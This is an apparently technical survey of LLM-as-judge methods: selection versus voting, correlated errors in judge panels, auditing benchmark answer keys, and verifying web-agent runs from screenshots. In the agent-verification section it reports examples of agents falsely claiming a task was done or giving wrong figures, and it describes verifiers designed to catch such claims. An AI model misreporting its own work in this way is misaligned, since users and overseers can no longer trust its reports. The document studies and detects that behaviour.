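When exactly one answer was right, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset, and Qwen 2.5 14B 69% to 80% of the time. The judges tended to side with the stronger model even when it was wrong, so their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model had written the right answer but was often below 20% when the weaker model had.

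The judges therefore added little. Averaged over all pairs, the answers Qwen 2.5 14B chose were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the better model's in each pair, and the answers Llama 3.1 70B chose were 0.3 points more accurate. These averages are a somewhat harsh test, because they include pairs such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 72B, where the weaker model is rarely right when the stronger one is wrong.

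Stephan and colleagues also tried having the judge model answer the question itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers. For each of the four largest judges, voting was on average at least as accurate as letting the judge choose. Comparing the two methods is worthwhile for anyone planning to use a judge this way, since they take a similar number of model calls.

They suspect that judges respond partly to the way stronger models write. Simple classifiers given only word choice or grammatical patterns predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts. This evidence is limited because stronger models write differently and are also right more often, so even a careful judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from style.

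The same bias does little harm when the goal is to rank models. All the large judges chose more answers from the better model of each pair. These models all date from 2024, so the size of the bias in current judges is uncertain. A tester can check for the bias by calculating the judge's accuracy separately for questions that only the stronger model gets right and questions that only the weaker model gets right.

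### Picking a winner or scoring each candidate

A judge can choose among several models' answers by comparing them with each other or by scoring each one alone and picking the highest score. Scoring takes less compute but often produces ties.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which a judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Choosing the answer with the top score captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice, even though the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels.

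Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and 67% of the pairs were tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, the judge captured 61% of the possible gain when asked to compare the answers directly, up from 21%.

Kwok and colleagues reduce ties in another way. A model that writes "5" as its score usually gave some probability to other scores too. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2. Both would normally receive a 5. Averaging over the probabilities gives 4.6 and 4.8, so the second answer wins:

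score = Σ P(v) × v, summed over the possible scores v

One example compares two attempts to speed up a database query, one of which did not include a check that the new query gave the same results on the real database. In 100 trials, the ordinary judge on a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaged scores, it preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. If ties had been broken by coin flip, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times, so the improvement is closer to 13 trials than 57. A 20-point scale raised the number of correct preferences from 69 to 77.

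To avoid comparing every pair, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in each position. They then compare all the candidates with the few that did best. With N candidates and k leaders, this takes

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. For 20 candidates and three leaders, that is 74 instead of 190.

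They also used the method to choose among five attempts by the same model, GPT-5.5, at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On open-ended tasks, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that the gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. However, the model that graded the chosen answers came from the same family as one of the judges, so some of this gain may reflect a tendency of both models to favor similar answers.

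A judge can show a gain more easily when all the candidates come from one model. No attempt is better than another on average, so any judge that chooses better than chance will beat a single attempt. A majority vote is harder to beat and doesn't need a judge.

### Majority voting and split decisions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared selection rules on identical sets of candidates. They drew 16,278 questions from five benchmarks and formed about 81,000 pools of eight answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers and also ranked them as the judge:

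| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random candidate | 42.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| The judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | about 70.9% |

The last rule gives more weight to the votes of candidates that the judge ranks highly. With eight candidates, for example, the weights could be squares, from 64 for first place down to 1 for last. If the two top-ranked candidates agree, their combined weight of 113 beats the other six, which total 91. The top-ranked candidate alone has 64 and loses if the other seven agree. A minority answer can therefore win if the judge ranks it highly, but usually only if more than one candidate gave it.

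The judge's first choice beat voting by 7.9 points on questions where 12.5% to 62.5% of the model's attempts were correct. Where more than 62.5% but not all were correct, it did 3.2 points worse than voting because the judge sometimes rejected a correct majority. The judge's ranking was least reliable on the questions with the fewest correct attempts, where it placed right answers below wrong ones more often than not. Its first choice still beat voting by 6 points on questions where less than 12.5% of attempts were correct, because voting does so badly there that even a poor judge can improve on it.

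The judge's advantage over voting also depends on the number of candidates. It was 13.5 points with two candidates but disappeared at about 14 candidates, since a larger pool gives the correct answer a better chance of winning the vote. The cost of judging per 1,000 extra correct answers rose from $0.10 with two candidates to $6.28 with 14.

These figures probably overstate the value of selection in ordinary use. On multiple-choice questions, Ji and colleagues got varied candidates by asking the model to consider a different answer option in each attempt. That instruction may have lowered the accuracy of a single attempt and spread the errors over more options. The accuracy of a single answer without that instruction would be a fairer baseline than the 42.5%.

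In their most striking result, DeepSeek judged pools of 16 answers that Mimo v2.5, a model from another developer, had written with its reasoning turned off. A majority vote scored 20% and DeepSeek's choice scored 58%. DeepSeek may have recognised the right answers because it could solve the questions itself, so the result also needs to be compared with DeepSeek's score when asked directly, which might be as high. When Mimo wrote the answers with its reasoning on, the judge raised accuracy only from 62% to 65%.

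The results suggest keeping an answer that has a clear majority and calling the judge only when the candidates are split. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, He, He and colleagues (2026) call the judge only if the answers aren't unanimous. Their judge compares the arguments for each answer without being told how many candidates support it, which should make it less likely to choose a popular mistake. Skipping the judge when the answers are unanimous saves money on easy questions, but it also means the judge can't correct a mistake that every candidate makes.

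Letting the models discuss their answers first added little in another of Ji and colleagues' experiments. On 2,450 medical questions, a single answer was right 39.9% of the time and a vote among five 41.1%. A committee whose members read each other's answers and revised their own before a judge decided scored 42.2%, using more than twice as many tokens as the vote. The oracle accuracy was at least 13 points higher than any of these. When the most common first answer was wrong but a less common one was right, the committee still reported the most common one 73% of the time.

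### Requiring evidence for an override

A judge could also have limited power to overrule the majority. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested such a rule with DeepSeek-R1 7B as the judge. The candidates came from small models with 3 billion parameters. One dataset was GSM8K, and the other was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The table gives the number of questions each method got right:

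| Method | GSM8K (of 500) | HotpotQA (of 300) | HotpotQA, final check (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 277 | 46 | 4 |
| Majority vote | 279 | 46 | 6 |
| The judge's choice | 284 | 47 | 3 |
| The evidence rule | 291 | 52 | 8 |

When the judge had full control, it beat the majority vote by 1.0 percentage point on GSM8K. It lost to the majority vote by 10 points on the final check, a set of 30 new questions that the researchers used only once, after they had finalized their rule.

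On HotpotQA, the system starts with the majority answer. It switches to the judge's choice only if that choice appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority answer doesn't. If neither appears, the system can use a third answer that a model worked out separately, as long as that answer appears in the documents. This rule is meant to stop a fluent but unsupported argument from displacing an answer that the documents support.

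GSM8K has no documents to quote, so the system uses a different rule there. A model solves the problem again and checks its result, and the system returns that number if the output is readable. Otherwise it returns the majority answer. The system ignores the judge's choice, so the 12 extra correct answers over the majority vote come from solving the problem again, not from limiting the judge.

The HotpotQA results do test the evidence rule, and the gains are encouraging but small. On the 300 questions, the rule got six more right than the majority vote and five more than the judge. On the final check of 30 questions, it kept the majority answer for 22 and replaced it for eight. Two of the replacements turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the other six left the score unchanged. The researchers stress that the rule never overturned a correct majority, but it had few chances to, because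 the majority was right on only six of the 30 questions.

The judge's ten-point loss on the final check amounts to only three questions. Even if the judge lost three correct answers and gained none, which is the clearest result these totals allow, a difference at least that large would arise by chance a quarter of the time. The paper's claim that the judge "destroys accuracy" is therefore much too strong. The judge was also a small reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, and a software defect had affected some of the candidates, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how a frontier judge would perform.

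The idea behind the rule is still sensible, but the quotation check is crude. It rejects a correct answer that the documents phrase differently. It also accepts any name or date that appears in the documents, even if it doesn't answer the question. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Qatar, the check would accept "Dubai" if a document about the Gulf states mentions it. A designer could ask the judge for the sentence that supports its choice and have a second model check it, though that check could also be wrong.

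### A frontier judge on ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a more favorable result. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. Johan Land, an independent researcher, reports that his system solved 72.9% of the benchmark's semi-private tasks, which he couldn't see, at about $39 per task. The best single model on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%.

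The system generates up to 29 candidate grids with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts use text, some use pictures of the grids, and some write code. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each receives the puzzle and every candidate's grid and reasoning in a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, and picks the two best answers. A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

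Land measured the effect of judging on the public tasks, for which he had full records. They contain 167 test grids:

| Method | Grids solved (of 167) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two most common candidates | 120 | 72% |
| The judges' choices among the candidates | 127 | 76% |
| The judges' choices, with new grids allowed | 128 | 77% |
| Oracle | 144 | 86% |

Most of the system's lead over single models seems to come from generating many varied candidates, because voting alone would have solved 72% of the public grids. Judging added about four points for 13% of the total cost. The comparison with single models is approximate because their scores are from the semi-private tasks.

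In all seven extra grids, the correct answer was not the most common one. In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges found that the candidates mostly agreed about the rule but differed on what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. Simple vote counting can't do this, although having two guesses also made the task easier than picking one winner.

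The judges missed the right answer in 17 puzzles where a candidate had found it. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the test grid added walls. Most candidates ignored the walls. A few handled them correctly, but the judge dismissed those as outliers. Land points out that the examples often fit more than one rule, so the judge faces the same ambiguity as the candidates.

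Land also tried a judge that checked whether each candidate's reasoning was logical. It failed because a wrong rule can still explain all the examples. He attributes the better results of his final design to showing the judge all the reasoning at once, but he didn't test the judges with the grids alone, so the benefit of the reasoning is unproven.

The seven-grid gain comes from one run on tasks that Land had used to tune the system, and he calculated it afterwards from the stored answers. The judges also saw the candidates in the same order every time. The semi-private score is stronger evidence that the whole system works, but it can't show how much the judges contributed. Land notes that newer single models have narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

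### Writing a new answer

A judge that only selects can never exceed the oracle accuracy, but one that writes a new answer from the candidates can, because it may combine correct parts of several wrong answers. Land's judges proposed new grids 17 times, and this solved only one extra puzzle, which all 29 candidates had failed.

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) found a similarly low rate, with the new answer right and every candidate wrong on about 1% of all questions. The new answer differed from the majority vote on 5% to 7% of questions, and on those it was more accurate on average. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, writing a new answer beat the selection methods by a statistically significant margin.

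*When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports the opposite, with selection doing far better than synthesis. Its explanation is that a varied group of candidates is valuable because one of them may be excellent, and blending dilutes that one with weaker material. A blend can also be less coherent than any of its sources. But in this experiment Claude Sonnet combined the answers in a single round, so a better writer or a second draft might have improved the results.

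The results may conflict because writers use the candidates differently. A writer that treats them as hints while solving the problem again can correct their mistakes, but one that tries to include something from each may copy those mistakes. For facts or calculations, a new answer also needs its own check, because the candidates' votes and tests don't apply to it. Land's judges, for example, wrote new grids directly, without code that could be run on the examples.

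*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) compares its combined answers with those of each contributing model, including the best one. That is the right baseline, but if the model that writes the combined answer is not one of the contributors, its own answers to the same questions are needed as a second baseline, because a strong model might have produced the same answer without reading the others.

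## Using a panel of judges

A benchmark can also collect verdicts from several judges and take the majority. This reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks on the score, including any preference for its own answers. Extra judges improve accuracy more when they make different mistakes.

### What a vote adds

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of outputs (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and using three judges triples the cost without improving accuracy. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each judge is right only 40% of the time on some type of output, the majority of three independent judges is right 35% of the time.

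Real panels usually fall between independence and identical mistakes. A common measure is the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose that outputs vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, a standard statistical model, and that every judge does worse on the harder ones. For judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy is then:

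| Error correlation | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.25 | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three judges gain only 1.6 points over one, and two more judges add half a point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, for panels made of repeated votes from one model, predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points on two sets of test cases. Mixing models from different families while keeping the same prompt didn't make the errors independent either.

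### Panels that solve the problem themselves

A panel can't copy a mistake from an answer it never sees. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Four models (Qwen3-235B itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once each, and the system chose the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members. Liu compared this with other ways of choosing from the same 12 candidates, including four reward models, which are models trained to score answers:

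| How the system chose | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 (500 problems) | GPQA (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| One model scoring each candidate | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Best of the four reward models | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Panel of four models | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Oracle | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The panel matched or beat every reward model, though its lead over the best one wasn't statistically significant on MATH-500 or GPQA. The reward models specialise in maths, so GPQA's science questions are outside their training. The panel needs no training, but it has to write four full solutions to each problem. Starting with two models and calling the others only when those two disagreed cut this to 2.2 solutions per MATH-500 problem and kept the full panel's accuracy.

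The 20-point gain over Qwen's own majority on AIME 2024, a maths competition, is six problems. The other members might also simply be better at maths. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with panels that sampled one model repeatedly, at the same average accuracy. The panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA was only −0.8 to 3.6 points. Liu also notes that the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal.

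Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models, and 0.47 for models from different families. The advantage of mixing families is less certain than these averages suggest, because the Qwen panel's errors were less correlated than the mixed panel's on three of the five benchmarks. Without the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the averages for the Qwen and mixed panels are almost equal.

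### Predicting a panel's accuracy

Panel members who write their own answers can be wrong in different ways. If two of four members are right and the other two give different wrong answers, the right answer still wins the vote. Liu's formula for a panel's accuracy therefore uses the members' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a wrong member gives the most common wrong answer.

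The same quantities predict how often all M members agree on one wrong answer, which Liu calls the shared-error floor:

floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here p is the probability that a member solves a particular problem, and E is the average over problems, whose difficulty follows the beta distribution set by a and ρ. With three members, an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, all three fail on 8.8% of problems, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.5, they all give the common wrong answer in one-eighth of those cases, or 1.1% of problems.

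A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so s is 1 and the floor stays at 8.8%. This is an important reason to expect less from a panel that grades answers than from one that solves problems.

Across seven benchmarks, the formula's predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. The formula requires a few hundred labelled problems from the same field, so it can't replace trusted labels. Using a single value of s also failed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, where the predicted floor was 41% and the observed floor was 14%. Liu fixed this by measuring the shares of several common wrong answers. Shares measured on the other six benchmarks predicted accuracy just as well, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from fitting each benchmark separately.

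On six of the 198 GPQA questions, all four panel members agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two of these answers were right, but the grader didn't recognise their wording. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. For example, all four gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gave 11.44 kJ per gram, which Liu describes as the same quantity in other units. Whether the models were wrong depends on what the question asked for.

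The panel solved only 37% of GPQA when it answered directly, although Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet alone could solve 63%. The grader may therefore have rejected other correct answers too. The floor was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and 3.0% on GPQA, although Liu describes it as near zero on competition maths and higher on science.

The floor limits how far a user can trust a unanimous panel. On MATH-500, the four members were unanimous on 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, only 77% of their unanimous answers were right.

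### Panels that grade

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) use a panel of judges to grade answers to questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each judge whether an answer states a fact from an expert-written list, and the majority verdict stands. Pairs of these judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the facts. When the panel graded the same answers several times, the standard deviation of a model's total score was less than 0.2 percentage points. Shaik and colleagues seem right to conclude that the verdicts are stable, but they can still be wrong.

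Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges' verdicts with human labels on nine datasets. One judge was Jev, a cheap decision model of the kind Lukassen and colleagues tested. From each of the seven datasets with graded scales, they took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about, 84 in total, and checked how three language models had judged the same items: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

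The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%, given how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and label. The median of the three verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items. It also matched 73 of 84 confident errors by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

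Confident errors are probably shared more often than others, but the language models also repeated Jev's errors in general more often than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. The median of the three models' scores wasn't significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the nine datasets. This comparison favours the best judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked it after seeing the results, but on some datasets the gap was large. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, Gemini alone matched the human score 30% of the time and the median 17%.

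Jev and the three language models all scored these essays lower than people did. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every score by one level, each judge's accuracy rose to between 47% and 60%. They chose this shift after seeing the data, so its benefit may be smaller on new essays. The result still shows that correcting scores can sometimes remove a bias that all the judges share, while voting leaves it in place.

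Some of these shared errors may be problems with the labels. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In one case, the criterion asked whether a chatbot's reply used a fact it had been given, but the conversation contained no fact. All three raters said the reply met the criterion and all the judges said it didn't, which seems the better reading. But unclear labels don't explain all the errors. On HealthBench, the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 32 of 36 verdicts on these 12 items, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

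Rao and Callison-Burch cite two earlier studies that suggest the problem extends beyond these judges. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When more expensive models from the same companies replaced the three language models, they still repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors, which fits this pattern.

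This is a reason to expect smaller gains from panels of strong models, but not a reason to use weak ones. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time and always make the same mistakes still slightly outperform three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time.

### Checking what the panel accepts

If a panel's members all lack the same fact, giving them a reference may help more than adding another member. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three small open models that judged whether short claims were true. Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false ones by changing a number or a name.

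Without a reference, all three judges accepted the same 15.9% of the claims with a false number, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. All three also accepted the same 3.1% of the claims with a false name, 18 times the rate expected from independent errors. (Both figures leave out claims that GPT-4o also failed to reject.) The ratio was higher for false names even though the judges accepted fewer of them, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

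The error correlation for false numbers was 0.40. A standard approximation says that n votes with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At 0.40, three judges are worth 1.7 votes and nine are worth 2.1. Zhou and Lin cite a paper by Kohli (2026) with a similar message in its title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

A system that checks a reference only when the judges disagree will miss the claims they all wrongly accept. Zhou and Lin instead measure how the panel behaves on a labelled sample. They flag it as high-risk if three conditions hold: the error correlation exceeds 0.15, unanimous false acceptances exceed 1.5 times the expected rate, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. If a panel is flagged, the same judges recheck every claim it accepts, this time with a trusted reference, but they don't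 revisit the claims it rejects.

They compared several policies on new claims, half of them true and half with a false number:

| When the judges see a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 43% | 58% | 0 |
| When they disagree | 20% | 76% | 420 |
| When the majority accepts the claim | 0% | 58% | 454 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 900 |

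For a flagged panel, JuryProbe is identical to the third policy, so it adds only a way to decide whether that policy is needed. The policy stops false acceptances but rejects 42% of true claims. Always using a reference avoids this, but someone has to find a reference for every claim, which Zhou and Lin consider the main drawback.

The zero error rates are a best case, because each reference directly contradicted the false claim. Zhou and Lin also tried using a simple keyword search to find references for SciFact, a set of scientific claims. False acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptances of true claims fell from 60% to about 30%. References also did harm on claims that contradicted themselves, where the panel accepted 1% of the false ones without a reference and 14% with one. The judges were asked whether each claim was consistent with its reference, so they may have overlooked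 the self-contradiction.

Using larger models didn't remove the shared errors. Without references, a panel of larger models accepted 44 of 190 false SciFact claims, 21 of them unanimously. The small panel accepted about as many (40), but only 10 unanimously. This is only one comparison, but it is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Using a panel to audit an answer key

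When a panel unanimously contradicts an official answer, it is more likely to be right if its members rarely make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and the panel unanimously gives the right answer to half of those questions. It will then correctly contradict the official answer on 1% of all questions. If the panel also agrees on a wrong answer to 2% of the questions whose official answer is right, it will be correct in about a third of the cases where it unanimously contradicts the official answer. Lowering that 2% to 0.1% raises the share to about 91%.

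*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) used a panel to review disputes with the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. The Theoria system rewrites a solution as a series of small steps and has judges check the justification for each one. It certified 105 of 185 answers to questions from a cleaned-up version of the exam, and nine of those 105 contradicted the official answer.

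Four judges, two based on GPT and two on Claude, voted on each of these nine disputes. They could choose Theoria's answer, the official answer or neither, first without knowing which answer was which and then with both labelled. An answer needed at least three of the four votes in both rounds to win. Theoria's answer won two disputes, the official answer won one, and the other six remained ambiguous.

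Knowing which answer was official may have affected some votes. On one question, three judges favoured Theoria and none favoured the key when the answers were anonymous. When the answers were labelled, one favoured Theoria and two favoured the key. Saldivar and Slivinski describe the effect of the labels as minimal, but this case is a good reason to hide them.

Of Theoria's certified answers, 91.4% matched the official key. Saldivar and Slivinski also report a figure of 100%, which counts all nine disputed answers as defensible. That is too generous, because it includes the answer that the panel rejected 3–0 and then 4–0. Counting only the two disputes that Theoria won would raise the 91.4% to 93.3%.

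The result is more useful for finding questions to review than for correcting the answer key. An expert could start with the two official answers that the panel rejected. The six ambiguous questions might need clearer wording or a second accepted answer, and replacing the official answers with the panel's preferred answers would hide that problem. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than four independent opinions because the judges come from only two model families.

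In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had people review the disagreements instead. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for unsupported claims in news summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. In about 9% of cases, the two models agreed with each other but not with the dataset's label. Two reviewers then examined all 41 QAGS-C summaries on which the models and the label didn't all agree, and 100 such summaries from SummEval.

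Where both models disagreed with the label, the final decision matched their judgment in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). The reviewers upheld 43 of the 44 cases in which both models had found an unsupported claim that the label missed, but only 27 of the 40 in which both models had cleared a summary that the dataset marked as faulty. One possible reason is that a reviewer can check a reported error by looking at a particular phrase, but has to check the whole summary to confirm that it has no errors.

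The second model's agreement added little. When only Gemini disagreed with the label, the final decision matched Gemini's judgment in 6 of 8 cases on QAGS-C and 20 of 27 on SummEval, about three-quarters on each.

The review also favoured the models in several ways. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, the final label was decided by a vote among the two reviewers, the two models and the original label. When both models disagreed with the original label, they would always win that vote three to two. Even so, the original label was kept in 14 of the 84 cases where both models disagreed with it.

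These results support using agreement between models to find labels that need another look, but a person should still check each label before changing it. Reviewers would be less likely to defer to the models if they compared the summary with the article before seeing the models' reasons or the original label. They should also check some summaries on which the models and the dataset agree, since both may be wrong.

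## Scoring computer-use agents from the record of a run

Checking the work of a computer-use agent, which operates a browser or a whole desktop, can mean going through fifty screenshots, and the fact that decides the verdict may be visible in only one. On a live website, a program usually can't check the result in the site's database instead. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes two other obstacles met while training web agents at Microsoft: many tasks need a login, and some sites restrict bots. A benchmark on live sites therefore relies on a judge that reads the record of the run, and its verdict depends heavily on which parts of the record it sees.

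### What earlier judges looked at

WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on live websites, has its own judge. As Rosset and colleagues describe it, this judge receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or by default the last 30 if there are too many. It doesn't see the list of actions. In its original test on 300 tasks, it agreed with people 85% of the time. A false final answer can mislead the judge, and it can miss an important screenshot in a long series.

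WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, tries to fix both problems. It lists the key points of the task, scores each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and passes only the most relevant ones to the final judging step, along with the full list of actions. Because it leaves out the agent's final answer, a false claim there can't mislead it, but it may not notice when an agent found the right information and then told the user something else.

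*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 expert-labelled runs from four agents on five benchmarks. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted 83% of the successful runs. Only about 27% of all the runs succeeded, so its false positive rate was probably around 14%. When most runs fail, a judge with that rate still accepts many failures.

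The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 84% but accepted only 56% of the successful runs. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Neither the rules nor the model judge ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, experts judged 42% of the runs by an agent using GPT-4o successful, and 33% of those by an agent using Qwen2.5-VL. Both the rules and the GPT-4o judge ranked the Qwen agent higher, by 29% to 26% and 53% to 50% respectively, although the judge's gap is only about two runs.

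Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's account of a run. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

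### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues designed their Universal Verifier, released in April 2026, to catch this kind of false claim. It consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and it works through a run in stages:

1. A model turns the user's request into a rubric, with points for each criterion, without seeing the run.
2. A model scores the criteria from the agent's actions and written claims alone.
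3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the program keeps the few most relevant ones for every criterion.
4. A model notes what each of these screenshots shows about its criterion.
5. A model rescores the rubric using these notes. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot wins.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
7. Another call decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.
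8. A final step classifies any failures and finds where in the run they happened.

In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, and it tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done. Writing the rubric first prevents this, but the model can still invent requirements. For a request to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, an early rubric also included criteria for ticket prices and web links. The run failed with 5 of 9 points, but passed with 5 of 6 when the invented criteria were removed.

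The criteria should also be independent, so that an agent loses points for a mistake only once. One user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but it lost none for the net worth because it reported Timberlake's correctly. Other criteria apply only under certain conditions. If a user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no such flight exists, the verifier drops the criterion about the price.

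Matching screenshots to each criterion keeps evidence from early in the run that a judge looking at only the last few screenshots would miss. Scoring the run with and without screenshots helps expose invented facts. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, while the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. This takes many model calls, about 65 for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

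The verifier gives two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

A run passes on process if its process score is at least 0.8. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

### A run blocked by a login wall

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a red kettle in a shopping basket, and the shop requires a login that the user hasn't provided. The rubric gives 3 points for finding the kettle, 2 for choosing red and 5 for adding it to the basket. The agent finds the red kettle, clicks "Add to basket", lands on the login page, tells the user about it and stops.

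The program keeps the screenshot of the login page as evidence for the last criterion. Rosset and colleagues' rules treat a login wall as outside the agent's control, so the agent keeps all 5 points and gets a process score of 1.0. The basket is still empty, so the outcome is a failure. Small changes to the run would change the results:

| What the agent does | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
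| Reaches the login page and reports it | 10/10 | Failure |
| Chooses a blue kettle, then reaches the login page and reports it | 8/10 | Failure |
| Reaches the login page but claims the kettle is in the basket | 5/10 | Failure |
| Puts the same red kettle in a basket at another shop | 10/10 | Success |

The points are invented, but they show that the weights matter. The agent that chose the wrong colour still reaches the 0.8 threshold, but would fall below it if the colour were worth 3 points out of 10. The last row assumes that the user cares more about the kettle than the shop.

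A developer who wants to improve the agent will learn more from the process score, since no change to the agent can supply a missing password. A user can learn from the outcome rate how often the agent completes its tasks. If more sites require logins, the outcome rate will fall even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Agreement with human labels

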